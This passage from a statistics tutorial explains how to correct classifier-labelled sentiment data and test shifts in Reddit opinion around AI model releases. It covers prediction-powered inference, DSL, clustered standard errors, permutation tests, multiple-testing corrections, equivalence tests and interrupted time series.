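The second part applies only to posts that people labelled. For the others, the adjusted value is the prediction. Suppose the classifier predicts 1 (negative) for 50 similar posts whose correct value is 0, and people label one post in 50. The labelled post gets 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.02 = −49. The other 49 keep their value of 1, so the total is 0, which is correct. A single post's adjusted value isn't meaningful by itself, but the average over all the posts is an unbiased estimate of the human share.

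DSL also fits a statistical model that predicts the human label from the classifier's output and other facts, such as the month. If the classifier's "negative" labels were right less often in August than in July, the model can adjust for that. The procedure never uses a post's own human label to make the prediction for that post, because doing so would make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

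### What the correction costs

In the July example, the corrected share has a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the 400 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the classifier would take about 1,000 human labels. The uncorrected share has a standard error of only 0.3 points, but that figure ignores labelling mistakes. The corrected difference between the two months is zero, give or take 4.4 points, so there could still have been a small real shift.

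PPI improves on human labels alone only if the classifier is accurate enough. If 30% of posts are negative, PPI stops helping once the classifier mislabels about one post in five. For a label that applies to 5% of posts, that limit is about one in 20. A later version of PPI can reduce the weight it gives to a poor classifier, to zero if necessary.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested each method on data that already had human labels for everything. They hid most of those labels, ran each method 2,000 times and calculated how far the estimated differences between groups typically were from the true ones. In one dataset, they compared hate speech on Twitter, YouTube and Reddit using 300 human labels. In another, they compared types of protest across years and regions using 450. The ranges in the table cover three language models.

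| Method | Typical error, hate speech | Typical error, protests |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 5.2 pp | 5.2 pp |
| Classifier's labels, uncorrected | 3.3–5.5 pp | 3.4–4.0 pp |
| PPI-style correction of those labels | 5.7–6.3 pp | 5.2–5.4 pp |
| DSL-style correction, using the model's probabilities | 4.7–4.8 pp | 4.1–4.3 pp |

The basic PPI-style correction did slightly worse than ignoring the language model. DSL did better, particularly when the model gave a probability for each label ("70% hate speech") instead of choosing one.

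The uncorrected labels often came closest to the truth. On these two datasets the models' errors were fairly similar across the groups, so there was little bias to remove, and correcting with a few hundred labels mostly added noise. On a third dataset, about opinion in news articles, one model's uncorrected probabilities gave a typical error of 16.8 points, which DSL reduced to 11.3. An analyst can't tell which case applies without some human labels. The uncorrected estimate may well be accurate, but its confidence interval doesn't account for the risk that it is biased.

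More machine labels are a poor substitute for human labels. Zhang and Martinez had seven models each judge 250 answers to reasoning questions ten times. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudges an answer usually misjudges it again. Using different models gives limited help because they are often wrong about the same cases. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) combined the votes of three models. In two-thirds of the cases where the combined vote was wrong, all three models were wrong.

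### A correction that cancels out

Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, used PPI on 17.7 million German tweets from 2021 to 2023. A language model labelled whether each tweet antagonised an opponent (treated them as an enemy, or insulted them), merely criticised one, or did neither. The two researchers also labelled 1,000 random tweets themselves. They initially disagreed on 256 and settled these by discussion.

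The model labelled 34.2% of the tweets as antagonising, and the correction lowered this to 32.7%, with an interval of about 2.5 points either way. The researchers calculated that an interval based only on the number of tweets (17.7 million) would have been about 0.02 points either way, so nearly all the uncertainty was about the labels.

They also reported that antagonism rose from 28% of tweets between October 2021 and July 2022 to 37% in the same months a year later. For this comparison they used all 1,000 human labels to correct every month, stating their assumption that the model's errors stayed constant. This subtracted the same 1.5 points from every month, so it improved the estimated level but left the 9-point rise the same as in the uncorrected labels.

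That rise would be inaccurate even if s and f were constant, because the average error that PPI subtracts also depends on the true share. With an s of 95% and an f of 10%, the error is +7 points when 20% of posts are negative and +3.7 points when 42% are. So if the German classifier's s and f stayed constant, the rise in its labels was smaller than the true rise. If s − f was 0.7, for example, the true rise was about 13 points.

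If the error rates changed, the true rise could be larger or smaller, and those rates may depend on who is tweeting. Pournaki and Olbrich found that the model overstated antagonism by 7.9 points among accounts they couldn't assign to a political camp, but understated it by 2.6 points among right-leaning ones. A change in the mix of accounts would therefore change the average error, though probably not by much. If unassigned accounts went from 15% to 40% of tweets, with the rest split evenly between left and right, the average error would change by about 2 points.

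A random sample of all German tweets also showed a rise, from 17.2% in March to May 2022 to 21.1% in January 2023. This is evidence that the increase wasn't confined to trending topics. But the same model labelled these tweets, and the researchers corrected the results with the same 1,000 labels, so the sample isn't independent evidence about drift.

They could have checked this by using those labels to correct each of the two ten-month periods separately. If the 1,000 tweets were spread evenly over time, about 370 came from each period, and the separate corrections would have widened the margin of error on the rise to about 6 points. A 9-point rise would still have exceeded that margin, unless the two corrections were very different.

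### A correction that follows the decades

Kostikova and colleagues had a harder problem because they wanted to compare speeches from 1867 with speeches from 2025. They collected about 63,000 passages about migrants from German parliamentary debates and had language models label each as expressing solidarity, anti-solidarity, both or neither. People also labelled 2,184 of the passages, sampled from each decade so that the correction could vary over time.

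The error rates varied over time. The models chose "neither" too often in every period, and most of all in texts from before 1900, where a speaker might express solidarity through a long argument about constitutional law. An uncorrected graph would therefore have made early politicians look more neutral than they were. The human annotators also agreed less on the older texts, so the reference labels were less reliable there too.

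To test DSL, the researchers pretended that people had labelled only a fifth of the 2,184 passages and tried to recover the trends in the full set of human labels. They repeated this with 300 different samples. The typical error in a decade's share fell from 7.7 percentage points to 4.2 for the four main labels, and from 12.4 to 4.4 for the label "neither".

DSL barely changed the pattern of rises and falls, raising the trends' average correlation with the human ones only from 0.88 to 0.90. The raw labels were enough to show in which decades solidarity was higher. DSL mattered for estimating how much higher it was, and for finer distinctions between kinds of solidarity, where the average correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.76. It made one rare label slightly worse because there were too few human examples to correct it reliably.

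Some of the models mistook a speaker's attack on an anti-migrant argument for agreement with it. A model could make the same mistake with a Reddit post such as "Everyone here says Claude has got dumber, and they're all wrong." Such posts would probably become more common during a backlash, as defenders repeat the complaints to answer them.

### Checking a series for drift

A change in the labelling model is the easiest kind of drift to detect. The analyst keeps a fixed set of a few hundred old posts and relabels them with the model every month. If the share labelled negative moves by more than the model's normal variation, the model or its settings must have changed, because the posts are the same. Labelling the entire series in one go with a downloaded model avoids the problem.

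Neither precaution detects changes in how people write. To detect those, annotators have to label random posts from each period. They should see posts from all periods shuffled together and without dates, or their standards may drift as they work. The analyst can then calculate s and f for each period and compare them.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in f from 10% to 15%, an analyst needs about 685 posts in each period that people have labelled as not negative. If 30% of posts are negative, that means labelling nearly 1,000 posts per period. A check of 150 posts that finds "no significant drift" is therefore weak evidence that the error rates are constant. It is better to correct each period with its own labels, and accept the wider interval, than to assume constant error rates because a test found no drift.

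Dobi and colleagues describe a routine that takes less work, for a series updated daily. Pinterest sends a random subsample of each day's items to human reviewers and keeps the same version of the labelling model where it can. When the measured share jumps, staff relabel the same items and have experts check the most influential ones before accepting the change as real. The company normally reports uncorrected figures. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the labelling bias gets close to the smallest change it wants to detect. The Reddit series needs correcting under the first rule, because an f of 10% is more than a quarter of the measured 38%.

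A large shift needs a much smaller check. If about 35% of posts were truly negative both before and after GPT-5, f would have had to jump from 10% to about 26% to produce the whole 10.3-point rise. Labelling about 140 random posts from each side of the release would give an 80% chance of detecting a jump that big.

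## Testing a difference between two periods

Once the posts are comparable and the labels are sound, the analyst can test whether the difference between two periods is larger than chance would produce. The shift for GPT-5 is significant by any reasonable test. Many smaller shifts are significant only if the test treats posts as independent, which they rarely are on a forum.

### The z-test and the chi-squared test

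The *two-proportion z-test* divides the difference between two shares by its standard error:

z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of negative posts before and after the release, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts in each period, and p is the share of negative posts in both periods combined. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 gives a p-value under 0.05.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues tested 35 releases. For each, they published the numbers of posts and the changes in the shares, but not the shares themselves, so the calculations here assume that 40% of the posts were negative.

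| | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts before | 7,588 | 6,770 |
| Posts after | 9,106 | 9,964 |
| Change in negative share | +10.3 pp | −2.5 pp |
| Standard error | 0.76 pp | 0.77 pp |
| z | 13.5 | −3.2 |

The assumption makes little difference. Any negative share from 30% to 50% would give a z between 13.3 and 14.5 for GPT-5.

The *chi-squared test* uses all three labels at once. The analyst makes a table with a row for each period and a column for each label, then works out how many posts each cell would contain if the shares hadn't changed. For example, 45.5% of the GPT-5 posts came before the release, so 45.5% of all the negative posts should have come before it too. The test adds up the gaps between the observed and expected counts:

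χ² = sum over the six cells of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

If sentiment did not change, χ² for a table of this size exceeds 5.99 5% of the time, and the p-value is e^(−χ²/2). The p-value is 0.003 for GPT-4.1 (χ² = 11.9) and about 2 × 10⁻³⁹ for GPT-5 (χ² = 178.1). The formula is unreliable when an expected count is below five, so for four releases with very few posts, the researchers compared the observed table with 200,000 random ones.

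The chi-squared test can detect shifts that a z-test of the negative share misses. Around Google's Gemini 2.5, the negative share rose by only 0.1 pp, but the positive share rose by 3.7 pp, and χ² was 14.1. Conversely, around OpenAI's o3, the negative share fell by 1.6 pp, which was significant by the z-test, but the chi-squared test gave a p-value of 0.066. An analyst interested in complaints should choose the z-test in advance, rather than run both tests and report whichever gives a significant result.

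Both tests also assume that the labels are correct. If the analyst has corrected the shares for labelling errors, the z formula should use the larger standard error from that correction.

### Why posts are not independent

A thousand Reddit posts contain less information than a thousand unrelated posts, because some people post repeatedly and discussion comes in bursts. Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and note that assuming independence is standard for this type of data.

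The *design effect* is the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of an estimate. If posts come in clusters of m, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two posts in the same cluster, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in their guide for economists, *Cluster-Robust Inference*, that ignoring clusters can cause enormous errors when the clusters are large, because the extra variance from correlation within clusters grows with their size.

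Around both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, the study had about 180 OpenAI posts a day. Suppose posts from the same day are very weakly correlated, at 0.01. If 40% of posts are negative overall, knowing that one post is negative raises the chance that another from the same day is negative to just 40.6%. Even with this weak correlation, the design effect is 1 + 179 × 0.01, or about 2.8, so the true standard error is 1.67 times the one in the table. Ignoring the sign, z falls from 3.2 to 1.9 for GPT-4.1, which is no longer significant, and from 13.5 to about 8 for GPT-5.

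The 0.01 is only an illustration, but an analyst can estimate the design effect from the daily shares of negative posts. If there were 180 independent posts a day, 40% of them negative on average, the daily share would have a standard deviation of 3.65 percentage points. If its actual standard deviation within each period is 6.1 points, the design effect is (6.1 ÷ 3.65)², or 2.8.

The GPT-5 shift would stop being significant only if the within-day correlation reached about 0.26. That would require the underlying negative share to swing by 25 points from day to day, which is hard to believe. The partial recovery around GPT-5.1 is less secure, because it would stop being significant at a correlation of about 0.035. That implies daily swings of about 9 points, which are quite possible on a forum where outages and disputes come and go.

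Repeat posters usually matter less than shared events. The r/ChatGPT study had about 1.5 posts per user, so even a strong correlation of 0.5 between posts by the same person would give a design effect of only about 1.3. In Lai's #keep4o sample, which had nearly four posts per account, the same correlation would give about 2.4. Both figures are somewhat too low because the formula assumes everyone posts equally often, but a few prolific accounts can dominate a forum.

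Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, used records of what Facebook users clicked to measure how often tests give false alarms. They repeatedly compared random groups of users whom Facebook had treated identically, so every significant difference was a false alarm. With two weeks of data on search results, a method that treated each observation as independent gave false alarms nearly 50% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Keeping each user's observations together brought the rate back to about 5%.

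### Resampling users or days

The *bootstrap* is a way to estimate a standard error from the data themselves. The analyst builds thousands of imitation datasets by drawing at random from the real one, and measures how much the result varies between them. To allow for dependence, the analyst draws whole clusters instead of single posts. With days as the clusters, the steps are:

1. Record the number of negative posts and the total number of posts on each day.
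2. From the 46 days before the release, draw 46 at random with replacement, so that some days appear twice or more and others not at all. Do the same for the 46 days after it.
3. Add up the posts on the drawn days and calculate the change in the negative share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. MacKinnon and colleagues suggest 9,999.
5. Use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, or the middle 95% of them as a confidence interval.

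To resample users instead, the analyst lists everyone who posted in either period and draws the same number of people with replacement. Each time someone is drawn, the analyst adds all their posts from both periods to the resample.

Resampling users assumes that different people's posts are independent, which an outage affecting everyone would violate. Resampling days allows for the outage but assumes that one day doesn't affect the next. If a grievance lasts for a week, resampling whole weeks is safer, and the time-series methods for autocorrelation are safer still.

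Bakshy and Eckles recommend clustering at least by the unit that an experiment assigns to conditions, which in their case was the user. A release divides days, not users, into before and after, so an analyst who can cluster by only one of the two should probably choose days.

The analyst can also resample both users and days. In each round, every user and every day gets a random weight, and the analyst multiplies the two to weight each post. A post by a user with a weight of 2 on a day with a weight of 3 counts six times. In one of Bakshy and Eckles's simulations of advertising, resampling only users produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 87.5% of the time. Resampling both made the intervals slightly too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow.

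None of these methods works well with very few clusters, and no number of clusters is always enough. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, standard formulas for clustered data can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters and unreliable with 200 very unequal ones. In an extreme simulation with 201 clusters, one of which held half the data, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them almost 50% of the time.

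Releases tend to make clusters unequal in size because the number of posts per day jumps, as it did on r/ChatGPT after GPT-5. A bootstrap sample might include the busiest day three times or leave it out, and the result would depend heavily on how often that day was drawn. For regressions, the guide recommends the *wild cluster bootstrap*, which keeps every cluster in every round and randomly flips the sign of each cluster's deviations from the no-change prediction. A simpler check is to leave out the two or three busiest days and see whether the conclusion still holds.

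### Shuffling the days

A *permutation test* measures how often a random division of the same days would produce a difference as large as the real one. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) begins with an example from the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1935. A colleague claimed they could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so someone guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right.

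For a release, the analyst shuffles days:

1. Calculate the change in the negative share and divide it by a standard error that allows for clustering.
2. Randomly reassign the labels "before" and "after" to whole days, keeping the number of days in each group the same.
3. Repeat the calculation in step 1 with the shuffled labels.
4. Do this m times, and count the number of shuffles, b, that give a result at least as far from zero as the real one.
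5. Calculate the p-value as (b + 1) ÷ (m + 1).

The added 1 counts the real arrangement, which is always one of the possibilities. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) illustrates why it matters with a test of 30,000 genes, none of which has any real effect, using 1,000 shuffles each. Without the added 1, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero and would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing.

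A test with few clusters can't produce a small p-value. If the analyst shuffles whole weeks and has four on each side, there are again 70 arrangements. Two of these are the most extreme result and its mirror image, so the p-value can't go below 2/70, or 0.029, however large the shift. With three weeks on each side the minimum is 0.10, so no shift could be significant at the 0.05 level. With six weeks on each side the minimum is 0.002.

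Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters*, adjusts the test for cases where some clusters vary much more than others. The adjusted test performs well with at least four clusters in the group affected by the change and a similar number in the other group. A 28-day window on each side just meets this minimum, with four weekly clusters per group.

The test is exact if the days are interchangeable when the release has no effect. They aren't interchangeable if complaints were already rising or if neighbouring days resemble each other. The days after a release also tend to have more posts, so their shares vary less by chance. Step 1 divides by a standard error because, as Ritzwoller and colleagues explain, a well-chosen statistic can keep the test approximately valid in large samples even when the two groups differ in such ways. Dividing by the standard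 error doesn't correct for dependence between days.

An analyst can adapt Bakshy and Eckles's false-alarm check to any of these methods by applying the method to many pairs of neighbouring periods with no release or major incident between them. If 20% of the pairs show a significant change instead of about 5%, the standard errors are too small.

### Thirty-five releases at once

Rahimzadeh and colleagues found significant shifts around 17 of the 35 releases. If none of the releases had coincided with a real change, and the test worked as intended, they would have expected fewer than two. They did not correct for the number of tests, because each test concerned a separate release. That is reasonable for a reader who set out to learn only about GPT-5, but a reader who scans the whole list for releases that moved opinion needs a correction because they are relying on all 35 tests.

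The *Bonferroni* correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here 0.05 ÷ 35 is 0.0014, which corresponds to a χ² of 13.10. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also means missing more real shifts.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of significant results that are false. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with k × 0.05 ÷ 35. The largest p-value at or below its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

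The table applies both corrections to the 17 releases, using p-values recalculated from the published χ². The last column divides χ² by a design effect calculated from each release's post counts and window length, assuming a within-day correlation of 0.01.

| Release | Change in negative share | χ² | p-value | Passes Bonferroni | Passes Benjamini–Hochberg | χ² allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
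| GPT-5 | +10.3 pp | 178.1 | <0.0001 | yes | yes | 63.8 |
| Claude 4 | −10.5 pp | 39.8 | <0.0001 | yes | yes | 31.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | −7.2 pp | 36.2 | <0.0001 | yes | yes | 29.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | −7.7 pp | 31.5 | <0.0001 | yes | yes | 22.0 |
| Claude 4.1 | +6.4 pp | 30.4 | <0.0001 | yes | yes | 19.8 |
| GPT-4 | −3.6 pp | 26.7 | <0.0001 | yes | yes | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | −4.3 pp | 25.4 | <0.0001 | yes | yes | 12.2 |
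| GPT-4.5 | −1.6 pp | 21.5 | <0.0001 | yes | yes | 9.6 |
| Grok 3 | +8.0 pp | 17.8 | 0.0001 | yes | yes | 17.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 | −1.9 pp | 16.8 | 0.0002 | yes | yes | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +16.0 pp | 14.5 | 0.0007 | yes | yes | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.1 pp | 14.1 | 0.0009 | yes | yes | 11.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | +19.7 pp | 14.0 | 0.0009 | yes | yes | 13.9 |
| o1 | −1.9 pp | 13.1 | 0.0014 | too close to tell | yes | 8.2 |
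| GPT-4.1 | −2.5 pp | 11.9 | 0.0026 | no | yes | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | −6.7 pp | 9.4 | 0.0091 | no | yes | 8.8 |
| Llama 3 | −1.8 pp | 6.0 | 0.050 | no | no | 5.6 |

Bonferroni leaves 13 releases, plus o1, whose rounded χ² is right at the cut-off. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves 16, removing only Meta's Llama 3.

*Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) explains that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee applies to independent tests and to some positively related ones. The tests of these releases don't qualify, because some of them share posts, which makes their results negatively correlated. Every company in the study has a pair of releases, such as Claude 4.1 and Claude 4.5, that share a period. For OpenAI, the 6,770 posts after GPT-4.5 are also the posts before GPT-4.1, which gives the two estimated changes a correlation of about −0.5.

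The test periods for GPT-4.1 and o3 overlap even more. Rahimzadeh and colleagues date the two releases three days apart, so the tests share about 43 of the 46 days on each side. Yet the p-value is 0.003 for GPT-4.1 and 0.066 for o3. The GPT-4.1 result is weak evidence of a shift because it is no longer significant at the 5% level when the dividing date moves by three days.

*Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes that many researchers, believing that Benjamini–Hochberg usually errs on the side of caution, use it where its guarantee doesn't apply. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) shows that it does not always err that way for correlated tests that look for changes in either direction. A stricter version, which first divides 0.05 by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/35 (about 4.15), works under any kind of dependence.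 It leaves 15 releases, removing Llama 3.2 as well.

Dependence between posts affects the results more than dependence between tests does. If posts from the same day have a correlation of just 0.01, the test statistics for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 fall below the ordinary threshold of 5.99, and only eight releases exceed the Bonferroni threshold of 13.10. Two of those eight, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek R1, had 47 and 119 posts before the release and thousands afterwards, so most of the later posts may have come from new people.

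The researchers did correct their tests of themes, such as complaints about removed features, for multiple comparisons. They reported the five largest rises and five largest falls around each of six releases, and 58 of these 60 changes remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction covering every theme tested, not just those reported. But the correction doesn't adjust the sizes of the changes, and the largest of many estimates tend to be inflated by chance.

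### Trivial changes and claims of no change

With 100,000 independent posts in each period, even a change of 0.43 points would be significant, so the analyst should also test against the smallest change that matters. For GPT-5, that threshold was a rise of 5 points, and the measured rise exceeded it by 5.3 points. With a design effect of 2.8, the standard error is 1.27 points, so the excess is still 4.2 standard errors. On the classifier's labels, the GPT-5 backlash was therefore significantly larger than the threshold.

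A claim that sentiment did *not* change needs its own test, called an *equivalence test*. Its null hypothesis is that sentiment changed by at least some margin, such as 5 points in either direction. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives the example of showing that a new variety of potato contains about as much of a certain molecule as an existing one.

The analyst runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of 5 points or more and the other to rule out a fall that large. Both must be significant at 0.05. The analyst doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because sentiment can't have both risen and fallen by that much. The standard error should use each period's own share instead of the pooled one, as *Equivalence Testing Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) advises, because the null hypothesis is no longer that the shares are equal.

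The analyst can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends publishing the interval with the margin so that readers can apply a different margin.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe sentiment as "genuinely stable" around the releases of Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and Gemini 1.0 through 2.0. The tests in the table check whether the share of negative posts was stable, again assuming a share of about 40%.

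| Release | Change in negative share | 90% interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | −0.5 pp | −3.8 to +2.8 | yes |
| Grok 4 | −0.8 pp | −3.2 to +1.6 | yes |
| Gemini 1.0 | +1.0 pp | −3.8 to +5.8 | no |
| Gemini 1.5 | +3.9 pp | +0.2 to +7.6 | no |
| Gemini 2.0 | +0.5 pp | −2.6 to +3.6 | yes |

Three of the five pass, and would still pass with a within-day correlation of 0.01. Gemini 1.0 may have been stable too, but the 370 posts from before its release are too few to show it. Complaints seem to have risen modestly after Gemini 1.5, though the study couldn't confirm this. With a margin of 3 points, none of the five would pass.

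A change can also be statistically significant and still count as equivalent to no change. GPT-4.1's fall of 2.5 points was significant under the ordinary test, but its 90% interval, from −3.8 to −1.2, lies within the equivalence margin.

### How many posts a test needs

*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a real change of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a change of d in a share near p, each period then needs about this many independent posts:

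n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many posts.

| Change to detect, near 40% | Independent posts per period | With a design effect of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pp | 380 | 1,100 |
| 5 pp | 1,500 | 4,200 |
| 3 pp | 4,200 | 11,700 |
| 2 pp | 9,400 | 26,400 |

At 180 posts a day, collecting 11,700 posts takes 65 days, longer than the study's 46-day windows for OpenAI. Collecting more posts from each day, for example by adding comments, would help less than you would expect from the table, because larger clusters raise the design effect. With 46 days in each period and a within-day correlation of 0.01, a study couldn't reliably detect a change smaller than about 2.9 points, even with an unlimited number of posts. Longer windows would make smaller changes detectable, but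 they are also more likely to include other events that affect sentiment.

*Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) describes the usual procedure for experiments: choose the smallest effect worth detecting, then calculate the sample size from it. For a past release the number of posts is already fixed, so the analyst instead calculates the smallest change the test could reliably detect. Around the release of Claude 3, the negative share fell by 9.2 points, which was not significant. With 88 posts before the release and 634 after, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 16 points or more. The result is therefore compatible with no change and with a fall nearly as large as any in the study.

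Samples that small also exaggerate the changes they detect. Around the release of Claude 3, only a measured change of about 11 points or more could have been significant. If the true fall was 5 points, any significant estimate would have been at least twice the true size.

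## Testing a trend or a break in a time series

A before-and-after test pools the posts on each side of a release and ignores their order within each period, so it can't distinguish a sudden jump from a slow climb that began months earlier. A daily or weekly series can show the difference, but its neighbouring values tend to be alike, and tests that ignore this too often find trends and breaks that aren't there.

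### Autocorrelation

*Autocorrelation* is the tendency of neighbouring days or weeks to have similar values. One week of angry posts on r/ChatGPT often follows another, because outages and disputes can last more than a week. The *lag-one correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between each week's deviation from the trend and the next week's. The analyst has to remove the trend first, because a steadily rising series looks strongly autocorrelated even if its weekly noise is independent.

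Suppose the correlation halves with each extra week: 0.5 between neighbouring weeks, 0.25 between weeks two apart, and so on. Then n weekly values carry about as much information on the mean as this many independent ones:

n × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

The OpenAI series has 162 weekly values. If ρ, the correlation between consecutive weeks, is 0.5, they carry as much information as 54 independent values, and the true standard error is 1.73 times the one that assumes independence. If ρ is 0.8, they carry only as much as 18. Switching to daily data gives seven times as many values but less than seven times the information, because neighbouring days are usually more alike than neighbouring weeks.

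### Measuring and testing a long-run trend

The *Theil–Sen slope* is the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. Suppose the negative share in five successive weeks is 30%, 31%, 33%, 60% and 35%. An ordinary regression line rises by 3.9 percentage points a week, mostly because of the fourth week. The Theil–Sen slope is 1.4 points a week, close to the trend in the other four weeks.

The *Mann–Kendall test* checks whether later values tend to be higher than earlier ones. Its statistic, S, is the number of pairs of weeks in which the later value is higher minus the number in which it is lower. In the example, nine pairs rise and one falls, so S is 8. Dividing S by the number of pairs gives *Kendall's tau*, which ranges from −1 (every pair falls) to 1 (every pair rises) and is 0.8 here. If there is no trend and the n weeks are independent, S has a mean of zero and a variance of n(n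 − 1)(2n + 5) ÷ 18.

For OpenAI's negative share, Rahimzadeh and colleagues report a tau of 0.587 and a slope of +0.117 points a week, or 18.8 points over the 161 weeks from the first observation to the last. A caption in the paper gives the unit as points per month, but the totals are consistent only with points per week. The later week was more negative in about 79% of the series' 13,041 pairs of weeks. S is 11.1 standard errors from zero by the formula that assumes independent weeks.

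Autocorrelation leaves the slope about right but makes the p-value too small. For the five clearest trends in positive or negative shares, the table shows z, the distance of S from zero in standard errors, calculated from the published tau values. The last column gives the lag-one correlation above which each trend would no longer be significant at the 0.05 level.

| Series | Total change | z if weeks are independent | z if ρ = 0.5 | Significance lost above |
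|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative | +18.8 pp | 11.1 | 6.4 | ρ = 0.94 |
| Google, negative | +14.6 pp | 6.2 | 3.6 | ρ = 0.82 |
| Meta, positive | +12.5 pp | 6.2 | 3.6 | ρ = 0.82 |
| Anthropic, positive | +12.2 pp | 6.5 | 3.8 | ρ = 0.83 |
| Anthropic, negative | −14.0 pp | −5.2 | −3.0 | ρ = 0.75 |

OpenAI's rise remains significant at any plausible level of autocorrelation. Anthropic's fall in negative posts is the least robust of the five changes. An autocorrelation of 0.75 is high but not implausible for a forum where one performance bug can dominate discussion for a month.

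The published p-values may already allow for some of this. For OpenAI's positive share, which hardly changed, the formula for independent weeks gives a p-value of 0.25, but the published value is 0.65. A correction for autocorrelation would produce the published value if it multiplied the variance by about 6.5. The same correction would reduce the z-score for OpenAI's negative share from 11.1 to 4.3, which gives a p-value of about 0.00001.

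The Mann–Kendall test would give a similar result for a smooth climb and for two large jumps with flat stretches between them, so a significant trend may not be a steady one. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call their slopes descriptive summaries, partly because of autocorrelation. They do not interpret DeepSeek's slope at all because the shock of the R1 release dominates that series.

### Standard errors that allow for autocorrelation

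*Newey–West standard errors* add the similarity between neighbouring weeks to the usual formula. Let γ₀ be the variance of the deviations and γₖ the covariance between deviations k weeks apart. For the mean of a series, the method replaces γ₀ with:

γ₀ + 2 × [sum over k from 1 to L of (1 − k ÷ (L + 1)) × γₖ]

The version for regression slopes works the same way. The analyst chooses L, the number of weeks over which to look for dependence. A common rule, 4 × (n ÷ 100)^(2/9) rounded down, gives L = 4 for 162 weeks. If ρ is 0.5, an L of 4 multiplies the variance by about 2.2 instead of the correct 3, so the standard error is still 14% too small. A larger L captures more of the dependence but makes the standard error estimate noisier.

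The *block bootstrap* resamples runs of consecutive weeks, so that most neighbours stay together:

1. Fit the trend and record each week's deviation from it.
2. Draw random blocks of, say, eight consecutive deviations, with replacement, and lay them end to end until there are 162.
3. Add them to the fitted trend to make an imitation series, and recalculate the slope.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, and use the standard deviation of the slopes as the standard error.

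Each join between blocks breaks some of the dependence. With a ρ of 0.5 and eight-week blocks, the procedure recovers about five-sixths of the true variance. Longer blocks recover more, but a short series contains too few of them. The 46 days before GPT-5 contain fewer than seven separate weeks, so neither method helps much with that period.

### Interrupted time series

An *interrupted time series* is a regression that tests whether a series changes level or slope at a known date. For a release in week r:

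share in week t = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·A + β₃·(t − r)·A + error

A is 0 before the release and 1 from the release onwards. The four coefficients are:

- β₀, the level at the start of the series;
- β₁, the weekly trend before the release;
- β₂, the immediate jump at the release;
- β₃, the change in the weekly trend after it.

The estimated effect k weeks after the release is β₂ + β₃·k, the gap between the fitted line and a continuation of the old trend. Suppose β₁ is 0.1, β₂ is 8 and β₃ is −0.4. Complaints jump by 8 points, but the gap shrinks by 0.4 points a week and closes after 20 weeks. Comparing the averages for the 20 weeks before and after the release would give a rise of 6.2 points. Two of those points come from the old trend, and the total doesn't show that the backlash had ended. The regression still needs Newey–West errors or a block bootstrap, because its ordinary standard errors assume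 independent weeks.

A coefficient on a release date isn't necessarily the effect of the release. At least four other things can produce a similar number.

First, a before-and-after comparison doesn't remove an existing trend, whereas the regression removes a straight one. OpenAI's negative share was rising by 0.117 points a week, and the midpoints of the 46-day periods before and after a release are 6.6 weeks apart, so the trend would add about 0.8 points to the change measured at any release. That barely affects GPT-5's 10.3 points. Google's periods are 104 days long, so a release that changed nothing would still appear to raise its negative share by 1.5 points.

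Another event may happen at about the same time as the one being tested. A timeline compiled by Dai and colleagues lists more than 50 launches, updates and news events for ChatGPT between its release and late 2025, about one every three weeks. For instance, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory feature on 29 April 2024, two weeks before GPT-4o. No regression on weekly data can reliably separate the effects of the two.

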